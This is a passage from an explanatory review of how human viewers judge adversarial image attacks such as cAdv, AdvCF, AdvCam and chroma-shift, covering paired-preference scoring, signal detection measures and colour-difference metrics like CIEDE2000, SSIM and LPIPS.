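The left side of the second equation is called the log odds. It is zero for an even split and grows as one side wins more often. Each percentage in the table therefore gives an estimate of the difference between two scores. For cAdv, the log odds are ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.229 against ReColorAdv, 0.754 against AdvCF and 1.046 against ColorFool. Because every pairing had the same number of judgements, a good estimate of cAdv's score is the average of these three numbers and a zero for cAdv against itself, which is 2.029/4, or 0.507. The same calculation for the others gives:

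| Attack | Sum of log odds | Score | Predicted share against an attack with a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 2.029 | 0.507 | 62% |
| ReColorAdv | 1.317 | 0.329 | 58% |
| AdvCF | −1.057 | −0.264 | 43% |
| ColorFool | −2.289 | −0.572 | 36% |

The attacks fall into two pairs. The gap between ReColorAdv and AdvCF is 0.59, while the gap is only 0.18 within the top pair and 0.31 within the bottom pair.

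The scores of cAdv and ColorFool differ by 1.079, which predicts that workers would choose cAdv 74.6% of the time. They chose it 74.0% of the time. This check slightly favours the model because the 74.0% helped to set the scores. A fairer check leaves out that pairing and uses each method's results against ReColorAdv. Workers preferred cAdv to ReColorAdv at odds of 1.26 to 1, and ReColorAdv to ColorFool at odds of 2.30 to 1. Under the model the odds multiply, which gives cAdv odds of 2.89 to 1 over ColorFool, or 74.3%.

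The scores fit worst for ReColorAdv against AdvCF, where they predict that workers would choose ReColorAdv 64.4% of the time and workers actually chose it 67.1% of the time. This 2.7-point error would be large if all the choices were independent, but it is unremarkable when workers who saw the same pyramid tend to agree. A single scale therefore summarises the study reasonably well.

### Why a high rank is not acceptability

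The scores have no natural zero, so they only show how the attacks compare with each other. Adding the same number to all four would leave every predicted percentage unchanged. This reflects a limit of the study, in which workers had to choose one altered image from every pyramid even if neither was acceptable to share. cAdv could therefore have come first whether nearly everyone or hardly anyone would share its images.

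Letting workers choose the original photo, which was in every pyramid but was not an option, would have fixed this. The results don't show whether they would have preferred it to cAdv's version 55% of the time or 95% of the time. cAdv's own study can't be used to estimate this, because its workers judged realism and probably saw many pairs of unrelated photos. Noise attacks would have been another useful comparison. Zhao and colleagues had already tuned two of them to a similar level of success against most of the unseen models, but left both out of the user study.

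An ordinary photo filter might be the best point of comparison, since people often share filtered photos. Shamsabadi and colleagues made this comparison for FilterFool, an attack that imitates standard filters for adjusting brightness or sharpening detail. They showed 33 people an image from the attack, the same photo with the ordinary filter, and the original for seven seconds, and asked whether the two filtered images differed. About 83% of the answers were no. This is evidence that FilterFool's images are about as acceptable as ordinary filtered ones, which is more useful to know than their place in a ranking. The sharing study provides no such evidence for AdvCF, even though AdvCF also works like a photo filter.

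Zhao and colleagues also built a version of AdvCF that steers images towards the look of a popular Instagram filter, which they present as a way to make the images more acceptable. The filters alone reduced a classifier's accuracy from 95% to about 87%, and the guided attack reduced it to under 9%. But the user study tested only the unguided version, so the claim about acceptability is supported only by example images.

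### The effect of showing the original

Zhao and colleagues had argued that people normally see adversarial images without the original, yet workers in their study saw the original above every pair. Some workers probably chose whichever version was closer to it. That would produce roughly the ranking the study found, because ReColorAdv changes brightness more than colour and cAdv's changes are often local, while ColorFool and AdvCF recolour large areas. Showing the original puts ColorFool at a particular disadvantage, because it recolours walls and curtains on the assumption that a viewer who has never seen the room will accept the new colours.

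The sharing scenario partly justifies the format, because people who post their own photos would make much the same comparison as the workers did. Strangers scrolling past the photos would not make that comparison and might well rank the four attacks differently.

### How the photos were selected

Zhao and colleagues selected the 222 photos from a set of 1,000, keeping a photo only if all four attacks had fooled at least one of the four unseen models with it. This is sensible for a fair comparison, since every attack then appears on the same photos and every image is a working adversarial image. But it excludes 78% of the photos, and the rest are probably unusual.

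The attacks fooled AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, on 57% to 70% of photos, compared with 27% to 42% for the other three unseen models, so many of the 222 photos probably qualified because of AlexNet. Fooling a stronger classifier might take more drastic recolouring, and the ranking could change if that made some attacks' images uglier than others. The selection also leaves out failures. ColorFool could not fool even the victim model on about 40% of the photos, and its images for the photos left out might have looked worse, because it keeps increasing its colour shifts until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

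Workers saw every image at 224 × 224 pixels, the only size that cAdv can produce and about 6 cm across on an ordinary desktop monitor. At that size, local stains and ragged outlines may be harder to see than an overall tint, which would help cAdv against AdvCF. AdvCF can also process photos at full size, which would matter to someone who wanted to post a large picture, but the study did not test this advantage.

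### A small panel on appeal

A second, much smaller study tested ACE against a wider range of methods. In MediaEval's *Pixel Privacy* research competition (2020), teams altered photos so that an automatic quality classifier would wrongly label them as low quality, with the aim of making personal photos harder to find through image search. The changes had to either be as hard to see as possible or make the photo more appealing. A jury of computer vision experts then judged the appeal of every entry that fooled the classifier often enough.

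Zhao (2020), in *Fooling Blind Image Quality Assessment by Optimizing a Human-Understandable Color Filter*, entered five versions of ACE, one guided by an Instagram filter. For each of 20 photos, seven people each picked the three most appealing versions, so an entry could receive at most 140 picks. The ACE entries received 2, 7, 6, 4 and 7.

Zhao reports 13 competing entries, but *Maintaining Human-Imperceptibility of Image Adversarial Attack by using Human-Aware Sensitivity Map* (Shen, Habibi and colleagues, 2020) describes the same panel and reports 17. Random picking would have given each entry about 32 picks with 13 entries, or 25 with 17. ACE did far worse than that in either case. Shen and colleagues' own entry received 74 picks. It added noise mostly where a network predicted that people would be least likely to notice it.

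Zhao attributes the failures to excessive colour and suggests that the quality classifier is harder to fool with smooth changes than an object classifier is. The attack therefore had to change the colours more, and the Instagram-guided version never reached the style it was meant to imitate. The panel judged ACE under unusually difficult conditions, so its verdict may not apply to the milder images that fool an object classifier.

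The panel also had only seven members, all experts, and the organisers chose the 20 photos on which the quality scores varied most. Picking the best three favours entries that barely change the photo, since the rules counted an invisible change as a success. It also doesn't show how bad the other entries were, because a version that every member ranked fourth would have received no picks. Unlike the sharing study, though, the panel compared colour changes with noise, and its members clearly preferred the noise.

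## AdvCam and other tests that show one image at a time

The AdvCF study showed the original photo above every pair, whereas a single-image test leaves it out. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested AdvCam this way. AdvCam is an attack that disguises its changes as natural styles such as stains, snow or fading. Viewers called its images "natural and realistic" 80.7% of the time, but they saw no unaltered photos, so nobody knows what score real photos would have received.

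### How AdvCam disguises a change

AdvCam uses style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the colours and textures of another. The attacker marks a region of the photo and chooses a second picture to supply the style. The software then alters the region to make this sum as small as possible:

L = L_style + L_content + L_smooth + λ L_adv

The first term measures how far the region is from the chosen style, the second how much of the original content it has lost, and the third how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. The last term is large when the classifier does not give the label the attacker wants. Raising λ makes the attack stronger but the disguise somewhat worse. AdvCam is an unrestricted attack, but it is only partly a colour attack because it also changes texture.

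The paper's examples include a stop sign that looks stained or covered in snow, but the images in the user study were less dramatic. Duan and colleagues took 150 photos of dustbins, backpacks, cannons, sports jerseys and mailboxes, and used another photo from the same category as the style, so a mailbox might take on the paintwork of a different mailbox. These objects can plausibly be almost any colour, and altered photos of faces or fruit might well have looked less natural.

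For comparison, the researchers attacked the same photos in two other ways. PGD (projected gradient descent) adds noise in small steps, with the change to each pixel capped here at 16/255. AdvPatch pastes a conspicuous round pattern onto the object. After the researchers discarded the images that failed to fool the classifier, 122 AdvCam, 132 PGD and 101 AdvPatch images remained.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 130 participants made 1,953 choices between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic". They chose "natural and realistic" for 80.7% of AdvCam images, 77.3% of PGD images and 19.0% of AdvPatch images. The stated margins, between 1.5 and 1.7 points, match one standard error if each image received about the same number of judgements. On that basis, the 95% range for the difference between AdvCam and PGD runs from about 1 point in PGD's favour to 8 points in AdvCam's, so Duan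 and colleagues' conclusion that AdvCam was as stealthy as PGD is reasonable.

### Why 80.7% is hard to interpret

Viewers rejected AdvCam's images 19.3% of the time. Some may have noticed the altered region, and some may have disliked something in the original photo, such as harsh flash or a cut-out white background. Others may have clicked at random.

Someone who clicks at random calls half the patches natural, so the patches' score of 19.0% means that random clicks made up at most 38% of the answers. The published numbers fit both that share and no random clicking at all. If random clicks made up 38%, then 99.5% of the remaining answers about AdvCam's images must have been "natural" to produce 80.7% overall. If there were none, attentive viewers rejected nearly one in five of AdvCam's images.

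The patches may also have made the other images look better. More than a quarter of the images in the study had a garish disc, and a viewer who has just seen one may judge a slightly odd-looking backpack more leniently.

The PGD images are not a reliable substitute for real photos. Their noise was capped at 16/255, about nine times the 0.007 in Goodfellow and colleagues' demonstration, and people can often see noise of that size. AdvCam may have matched PGD because both looked real or because both looked slightly wrong.

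### What real photos score

Colourisation researchers have run the same kind of test with real photos included. *ChromaGAN* (Vitoria, Raad and Ballester, 2019) showed non-experts 50 images one at a time and asked whether the colours were realistic, running the test 62 times. The images were drawn at random from a pool of 1,600. One in eight of the pool was a real photo, and the rest came from seven colouring methods. *Pixelated Semantic Colorization* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2019) asked 20 observers whether real and recoloured photos looked natural. Both studies tested the 2016 colouriser by Zhang and colleagues.

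| Images | Called natural in the ChromaGAN study | Called natural in the Pixelated Semantic Colorization study |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos | 87.1% | 99.58% |
| The study's own method | 76.9% | 94.65% |
| The 2016 colouriser | 52.2% | 88.66% |

ChromaGAN's 76.9% is only about 10 points below the figure for real photos in the top row, without which it would look mediocre. Such percentages are hard to compare between studies. In the last row, viewers accepted the same colouriser's work about half the time in one study and nearly nine times in ten in the other. The photos, their size and the wording of the question could all have contributed to the gap.

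Real photos can score much lower still. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, showed people ten photos one at a time and asked whether each had been digitally altered. Half had been altered, for example by airbrushing a face or reversing a shadow. In two experiments with about 700 people each, participants judged 72% of the originals to be unaltered in one and 58% in the other. AdvCam's 80.7% is higher than the scores for real photos in both of these experiments, but lower than those in both colourisation studies.

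*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did compare AdvCam with unaltered images. It used a driving simulator to produce images of cars with and without adversarial paintwork. The 126 participants saw one image at a time, for 2.5 seconds each, and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93. The most natural of the five attacks averaged 2.77, and AdvCam scored lower.

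The images were very different, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one. Li and colleagues used the cartoon character Pikachu as AdvCam's style, and a car with Pikachu on it looks much stranger than a repainted mailbox. Switching to a picture of a cat raised AdvCam's rating by 6%. The study does show that a real baseline can change how people judge an attack that its inventors called natural. Li and colleagues also looked at 20 papers that described physical attacks as natural or stealthy, and found that 11 ran no experiment to check this and only five asked human viewers.

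Some newer tests include real images from the start, as Fazlija and colleagues did in their single-image ratings. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), each participant judged 50 images for noise: ten photos, each in one clean and four noisy versions. The clean versions provide a baseline, but participants could compare the five versions of each photo from memory, so this is not quite a single-image test.

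### Separating sharp eyes from suspicion

Subtracting one percentage from another is a crude way to use a baseline, because some groups of viewers are readier than others to call images fake. Signal detection theory separates that readiness from the ability to tell altered images from real ones. It assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of being altered, that the strength of this impression follows a bell curve across images, and that the curve for altered images is shifted upwards. The viewer answers "altered" when the impression is stronger than a personal threshold.

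The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate H is the share of altered images that viewers flag, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of real images that they flag. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias is the position of the threshold:

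c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

If d′ is 0, viewers cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. An unbiased viewer is right about 69% of the time with a d′ of 1 and about 84% of the time with a d′ of 2. Viewers lean towards answering "real" if c is positive and "altered" if it is negative.

The two experiments by Nightingale and colleagues show why the distinction matters. The hit rate rose from 60% in the first to 65% in the second, but false alarms rose more, from 28% to 42%, so d′ fell from 0.80 to 0.56. The second experiment used new photos and made everyone search for the altered area, whatever they had answered. The researchers suggest that this made people look more carefully, and it may also have made them more suspicious.

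The same calculation largely resolves the disagreement between the two studies of the 2016 colouriser. In the ChromaGAN study, viewers called 47.8% of the colouriser's images and 12.9% of real photos unnatural, so d′ is 1.08. In the other study, the figures were 11.34% and 0.42%, so d′ is 1.43. The second group was apparently at least as good at telling the colouriser's images from real photos, but much less willing to call any image unnatural.

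The second d′ value is sensitive to small changes in the data, because 0.42% is only about one photo in 240. If observers had flagged 1.5% of real photos instead, d′ would have been 0.96. Even so, the large gap between the two acceptance rates seems to come mostly from a difference in bias.

For AdvCam, H is 19.3% and F is unknown. Using F from the colourisation studies gives a d′ of either 0.26 or 1.77. Using F from Nightingale and colleagues' first experiment gives −0.28, which would mean that AdvCam's images looked more natural than real photos. F cancels out when attacks in the same study are compared, so AdvCam's d′ is about 0.12 lower than PGD's and 1.75 lower than AdvPatch's regardless of F. The study therefore supports a ranking of the three attacks but does not show how close any of them came to looking real.

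### A worked example with noise

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates. Its attack, M-Attack-V2, makes AI models that describe pictures report something that isn't there. The attack adds noise and does not recolour anything, so its scores aren't evidence about colour attacks, but they are convenient for showing the calculation.

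Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The researchers ran the test with noise capped at 16 and at 8 on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Noise cap | Altered images flagged (H) | Clean images flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 1.04 |

In the first row, z(0.42) is −0.20 and z(0.02) is −2.05, a difference of 1.85. Zhao, Li and colleagues stress that 58% of the altered images passed as clean, but this is largely because viewers were cautious about flagging images. Viewers with the same sensitivity and no bias would have caught about 82% of the altered images and wrongly flagged about 18% of the clean ones. The same model predicts that in a paired test they would pick out the altered image about 90% of the time.

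Halving the noise cap lowered the hit rate by about a third, but it lowered d′ by more than half because false alarms also rose. The hit rate alone understates how much harder the fainter noise was to detect.

These values of d′ are approximate. With 25 clean images, a false-alarm rate of 2% is half an image per viewer, and a rate of 4% would lower the first d′ to 1.55. If a viewer has no false alarms, d′ has no finite value, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to replace the zero rate with 1/(2N), where N is the number of clean images. Here, 1/(2N) is 2%.

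### When viewers know how many images are altered

Participants in that test flagged about 11 of the 50 images, although 25 were altered. If they had been told to flag exactly 25, they would have had to flag one clean image for every altered image they missed, so H and F would add up to 100% and c would be 0. With the same d′ of 1.85, they would have flagged about 21 altered images and 4 clean ones. The hit rate would have risen from 42% to 82%, even though participants could see the noise no better.

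Zhao, Li and colleagues used this kind of instruction in a second task. They showed ten participants 40 images each, with noise capped at 16, told them that exactly half were altered, and asked them to select the 20 most altered. According to the paper, though, all 40 were altered, 10 by each of four attacks. Participants selected 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from the original M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2.

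These four percentages had to average 50%, because everyone selected 20 images out of 40. The task included no clean images, so the percentages can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate or a d′. They rank the attacks against one another, much as the sharing study ranked four colour attacks. M-Attack-V2 scored 32%, down from 42% in the first task, even though the noise cap was the same. This is probably because participants used many of their 20 selections on AnyAttack's images, where the noise was more visible. M-Attack-V2 could have scored well above 50% if the other three attacks had been subtler than it.

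People also adjust their threshold when nobody gives them a quota. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched for targets in displays such as medical images or simulated baggage scans. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare than when they appeared in about half the trials, but d′ showed no consistent change. For instance, in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate fell from 58% to 40% when targets appeared in 10% of trials instead of 50%. The false alarm rate also fell, from 2% to 0.4%, so d′ stayed at about 2.3 or 2.4.

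The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items shown one at a time without such feedback. In those experiments the shift was in the opposite direction, and people counted more items as belonging to a category as it became rarer. Judging single photos without feedback is more like sorting than searching, so it is hard to predict whether people would flag more or fewer altered images on a social media feed, where such images are rare, than in a test where half the images are altered.

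## Colour distance as a substitute for viewers

User studies take time and money, and researchers need a new one for every new attack. Many papers therefore report a proxy metric, a computed number used in place of human judgement. Most of these are full-reference metrics, which compare the altered image with its original. For colour changes, the obvious choice is the kind of formula that the paint and textile industries use to check whether two samples match. It predicts reasonably well whether people can see that a colour has changed, but is a poor guide to whether the new colour looks natural.

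### From CIELAB distance to CIEDE2000

The simplest colour distance treats CIELAB as ordinary three-dimensional space. If two colours differ by ΔL in lightness and by Δa and Δb on the colour axes, the distance between them is

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

In the earlier example, the wall changed from beige, about (77, 0, 11), to blue-grey, about (76, −5, −7). The distance between the two colours is √(1 + 25 + 324), or 18.7.

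The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) recommended this formula in 1976. Luo (2002), in *Development of colour-difference formulae*, reports that it fitted the experimental data of the time rather badly, though no worse than the alternatives. The main problem is that a difference of one unit is easier to see in some parts of the space than in others. In 2001 the CIE published a new formula, CIEDE2000, which makes five corrections to the simple distance.

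It begins by stretching the a axis by up to 50% for colours close to grey, so that a faint pink or green cast on a grey counts for more. It then describes each colour by its lightness, its chroma C (how far it is from grey) and its hue (its angle around the grey axis). The differences in these three quantities are ΔL, ΔC and ΔH, with the hue angle converted into a distance. The formula combines them like this:

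ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)]

The lightness divisor S_L is 1 for mid-tones and rises to about 1.75 near black and white, so a given difference in lightness counts for less there. The chroma divisor S_C is 1 + 0.045C, where C is the average chroma of the two colours. It is 1 for greys and about 4.6 for a vivid colour with a chroma of 80. It grows with chroma because a little extra yellow is easier to see on a grey card than on a lemon. The hue divisor S_H also grows with chroma, but more slowly and at a rate that depends on the hue.

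The last term, R_T, makes the result depend on how hue and chroma change together. It is close to zero except among blues, where CIELAB is least accurate. A vivid blue that loses some chroma while shifting towards purple gets a higher score than one that loses the same amount while shifting towards green.

| Pair of colours (L, a, b) | CIELAB distance | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grey (50, 0, 0) and a slightly tinted grey (50, −1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.37 |
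| Two strong yellow-greens, (60.26, −34.01, 36.27) and (60.46, −34.18, 39.44) | 3.18 | 1.26 |
| Vivid blue (50, 0, −82.75) and a purpler blue (50, 2.68, −79.78) | 4.00 | 2.04 |
| The same vivid blue and a greener blue (50, −2.68, −79.78) | 4.00 | 0.96 |

The first three CIEDE2000 values are test data from *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula* (Sharma, Wu and Dalal, 2005), and the fourth follows from the formula. Sharma and colleagues published the data because several programs on the internet, some from reputable sources, computed CIEDE2000 wrongly but still gave the right answers for the CIE's worked examples.

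### What the values mean

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual interpretation of CIEDE2000 colour distances. People cannot see a difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and can see one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Above 10, the two colours are clearly different.

These thresholds are for plain colour samples. In experiments of the kind Luo describes, people with normal colour vision typically judge whether two samples differ more or less than a fixed reference pair. Researchers convert many of these judgements into a visual difference for each pair, then adjust the formula until its values are roughly proportional to the visual differences.

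Industry also collects acceptability data, in which people decide whether a sample is close enough to a standard to sell. The developers of CIEDE2000 left these data out because production costs and customers' opinions influence such decisions. That was sensible for a formula about eyesight, but it means they did not fit CIEDE2000 to whether people mind a change, the subject of AdvCF's sharing study.

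The CIEDE2000 formula is also meant only for small differences. In *Mathematical Discontinuities in CIEDE2000 Color Difference Computations*, Sharma, Wu and colleagues (2004) found that its value can jump when a colour changes very slightly. The jumps are at most 0.274 for colours within 5 CIELAB units of each other, but much larger for colours further apart. Many colour attacks change colours by well over 5 units. A value of 14 still means that two colours look different, but there is little reason to think they look exactly twice as different as a pair with a value of 7.

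### Why a wall can change more than a face

Suppose an attack recolours a photo of a person standing in front of a wall. It changes the wall from greyish beige to mustard yellow and the person's skin from pinkish to sallow, while keeping lightness at 70 throughout.

| | Before (L, a, b) | After (L, a, b) | CIELAB distance | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | (70, 0, 10) | (70, 0, 40) | 30.0 | 14.1 |
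| Skin | (70, 15, 18) | (70, 5, 22) | 10.8 | 10.2 |

The wall's colour shifts nearly three times as far as the skin's in CIELAB, yet the wall may look normal while the person looks ill. CIEDE2000 narrows the gap because it reduces the wall's score much more than the skin's. The wall changes only in chroma, from 10 to 40, and the formula divides that change by an S_C of 2.125. The skin changes mostly in hue, where the divisor is only 1.22, so its score hardly falls. The wall still scores higher, and both scores are above 10.

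Better-fitted divisors would not solve this problem, because a formula that takes in only two colours must give the same colour change the same score on any object. If the wall had changed from the skin's original colour to the sallow one, its distances would also have been 10.8 and 10.2, but nobody would have found the new wall odd, because people know that walls come in almost any colour and healthy faces do not. Shamsabadi and colleagues similarly criticised attacks that shift hue and saturation without regard to content, since even small shifts can produce unnatural colours.

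Colour distance can also overstate how unnatural an image looks. If a photo has a yellow cast from poor lighting, an attack that happens to remove the cast will move nearly every colour a long way but may make the picture look more natural. In the 2016 colourisation study, people judged some recoloured photos more real than the originals for similar reasons. Meanwhile, any unaltered photo has a distance of zero, however strange its colours are.

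Colour distance is therefore most useful when viewers can compare the picture with its original, and it matters only indirectly in a single-image test.

### An attack that minimises colour distance

Before they developed AdvCF, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) built CIEDE2000 into an attack in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*. They aimed to make changes that are large in red, green and blue values but hard to see. Their method still changes each pixel separately, so it is closer to a noise attack than to ColorFool or cAdv.

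They illustrate the idea with a small patch of bright green. Random noise of up to 15 steps (out of 255) is visible when added to the green values but invisible when added to the blue values, even though its Lp norm is the same in both cases.

Their starting point was C&W, a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for an altered image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ f(x′)

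The first term is the squared L2 norm of the change. The function f falls as the victim model moves towards a wrong label, and stops falling once the model gives that label with a chosen level of confidence. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Zhao, Liu and Larson's first attack, PerC-C&W, replaces the first term with colour distance:

‖ΔE₀₀(x, x′)‖₂ + λ f(x′)

Finding a good λ for each photo is slow, so PerC-AL does without it. Each step makes the wrong label more likely if the current image does not yet fool the model, and reduces the colour distance if it does. PerC-AL takes up to 1,000 steps and, of the images that fool the model, keeps the one with the smallest colour distance.

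CIEDE2000 compares two colours, so anyone who wants to score a photo has to add a rule for combining pixels. Zhao and colleagues compute the distance for each of the n pixels and take the L2 norm of the results:

C₂ = √(ΔE₁² + ΔE₂² + … + ΔEₙ²)

Their photos had 299 × 299 pixels, so n was 89,401. In the main test, where the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, PerC-AL's images had an average C₂ of about 57. A photo gets that score if every pixel changes by 0.19, which should be invisible, or if 33 pixels change by 10 each and the rest stay the same. C₂ does not depend on where the changes are, so those 33 pixels could be scattered through a hedge, where nobody would notice them, or form a dot in a clear sky. *Measuring Perceptual Color Differences of Smartphone Photographs* (2022) similarly objects to averaging over pixels because people compare whole regions of a photo within their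 surroundings.

The table gives the results of that test at the largest computing budgets. I-FGSM makes a tiny change to almost every pixel, and DDN, like C&W, is designed to keep the L2 norm small. Dividing C₂ by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference per pixel.

| Attack | Largest change to a colour value, out of 255 | C₂ | Typical CIEDE2000 per pixel |
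|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1.6 | 318 | 1.06 |
| C&W | 8.5 | 114 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 7.6 | 112 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 15.6 | 68 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 17.0 | 57 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL roughly halved C₂ compared with C&W and DDN, but its largest changes were about twice as big as theirs. Because PerC-AL is designed to minimise C₂, its lower C₂ is not independent evidence about what people see. The typical colour differences for C&W and DDN were already well below 1, so the reduction may have made no difference to viewers.

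Zhao, Liu and Larson ran no user study. They show example images, which they recommend viewing on a screen. They say the benefit may be slight when the changes are small, and focus on attacks that make the model very confident in the wrong label, which require bigger changes. At the highest confidence they tested, the colour distance C₂ was 242 for C&W and 115 for their method, PerC-AL, and they judged that their images looked more acceptable. They acknowledge that their changes remain visible in smooth areas with weak colours.

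One partial remedy for the problem of position is to measure how much the pixel values vary within each 3 × 3 square and give less weight to colour differences in busy areas. The attack then shifts its changes from smooth areas, such as sky, to busy ones, such as a hedge. This accounts for how well a background hides a change, but not for whether the changed object is a wall or a face.

C₂ would be almost useless for comparing real colour attacks. The wall's change from beige to blue-grey has a CIEDE2000 of about 16. If the wall filled half of a 299 × 299 photo, C₂ would be about 3,400, roughly 60 times PerC-AL's score, even though viewers might not find the photo odd.

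Later work nevertheless adopted the idea quickly. Rony and colleagues built a faster attack that can minimise the same C₂, while *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) limits the simple CIELAB distance instead. A survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), repeats the claim that perceptual colour distance allows stronger attacks without making the changes easier to see, although the original paper did not test this with viewers.

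### Scores that look beyond single pixels

Two other full-reference metrics are common in this field, and both take account of how pixels are arranged. SSIM (structural similarity) compares small patches at the same position in the two images. If the patches have average values μₓ and μᵧ, variances σₓ² and σᵧ², and covariance σₓᵧ, then

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

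The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero and are usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. Identical patches score 1. The whole image's score is the average over all patches.

SSIM can distinguish the repainted wall from the speckled one, which an Lp norm cannot. On a flat beige wall with a red value of 200, lowering every red value to 170 gives an SSIM of 0.99 for that channel. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel's red value by 30 gives about 0.06, because it adds a lot of variation that the original lacked. But SSIM penalises any smooth change of colour only lightly, including one that turns a face green. Software often computes SSIM on a grey version of the picture, where a recolouring that preserves brightness barely changes the score.

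LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two pictures using a neural network trained to classify images. It passes both pictures through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers each layer produces at each position. It then rescales these numbers so that no position or layer dominates, and measures the distance between the two sets. In the original version, researchers also used human judgements to weight the activations. A related metric, DISTS, combines separate comparisons of structure and texture.

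LPIPS compares images using networks trained on photos of objects, so it could respond differently to a green face and a green wall. But it measures distance from the original, so it would penalise a plausible new wall colour to some extent.

### The chroma-shift attack

Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, evaluated their attack with LPIPS and DISTS instead of CIEDE2000. The attack is a variant of stAdv, which distorts a picture by moving its pixels slightly. Chroma-shift separates the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, then moves only the colours. The result is like a slightly misaligned print: the outlines stay sharp but some colour spills over them. People are less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness, which is also why image and video compression discards more colour detail.

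A pixel-by-pixel colour distance would probably exaggerate how visible a colour spill is. If the red of a shirt spills one pixel into a green lawn, the pixels along the edge change a lot, but the line is so thin that few people would see it.

On photos from the dataset that Zhao, Liu and Larson used, chroma-shift averaged 0.009 on LPIPS and 0.010 on DISTS, compared with 0.021 and 0.040 for stAdv. C&W scored 0.013 and 0.009, which puts it further from the originals than chroma-shift on LPIPS but slightly closer on DISTS. The averages exclude 97 of the 1,000 photos because they had too little colour to shift.

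Aydin and colleagues noted that no metric represents human vision precisely, and they also ran a user study. They showed 77 participants an original photo next to a second image, with no time limit, and asked whether the second was the same or slightly distorted. For each of ten photos, the second image was the original again, a chroma-shift version or a stAdv version. Participants answered "the same" for 87.0% of the repeated originals, 77.5% of the chroma-shift images and 50.5% of the stAdv images.

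The repeated originals provide the baseline that the AdvCam study lacked. Participants called 13.0% of them distorted, compared with 22.5% of the chroma-shift images, which gives a d′ of about 0.37, compared with about 1.11 for stAdv. Chroma-shift was therefore visible, but hard to see. Assuming that participants called an image distorted 13% of the time when they noticed nothing, they noticed something in about 11% of the chroma-shift images and 42% of the stAdv images.

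Aydin and colleagues report 1,860 answers, but 77 people answering 30 questions each would give 2,310. The percentages fit 770 answers per type of image, so the 1,860 is probably a mistake. The small number of photos is a bigger weakness, since one or two unusually easy or difficult photos could shift the results considerably.

LPIPS and DISTS rank chroma-shift and stAdv in the same order as the viewers did. But with only two attacks, a metric unrelated to human vision would have an even chance of matching that order.

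### How well the metrics predict what people notice

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compared metrics with human answers on a larger scale. They tested seven attacks at three strengths each, including ReColorAdv, which applies one colour function to the whole photo. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw pairs made up of a real photo and an adversarial version of it. Each image appeared for a second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them, and workers then said whether the two were the same or different. Some extra pairs were identical, and workers called only 4.1% of those different.

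| Attack | Called different at low strength | At medium strength | At high strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with an L∞ cap (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Noise with an L2 cap | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG compression data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| stAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv (caps of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS caps of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
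| LPA (LPIPS caps of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

ReColorAdv was the easiest attack to notice at medium and high strength. At its medium cap of 0.06, which is the original setting, workers saw a difference in 42% of pairs. The sharing study used a cap of 0.18, higher than any tested here, so most viewers could probably have seen that ReColorAdv had changed the photo. They still preferred its images to AdvCF's about two times in three, which illustrates that visibility is a poor measure of acceptability.

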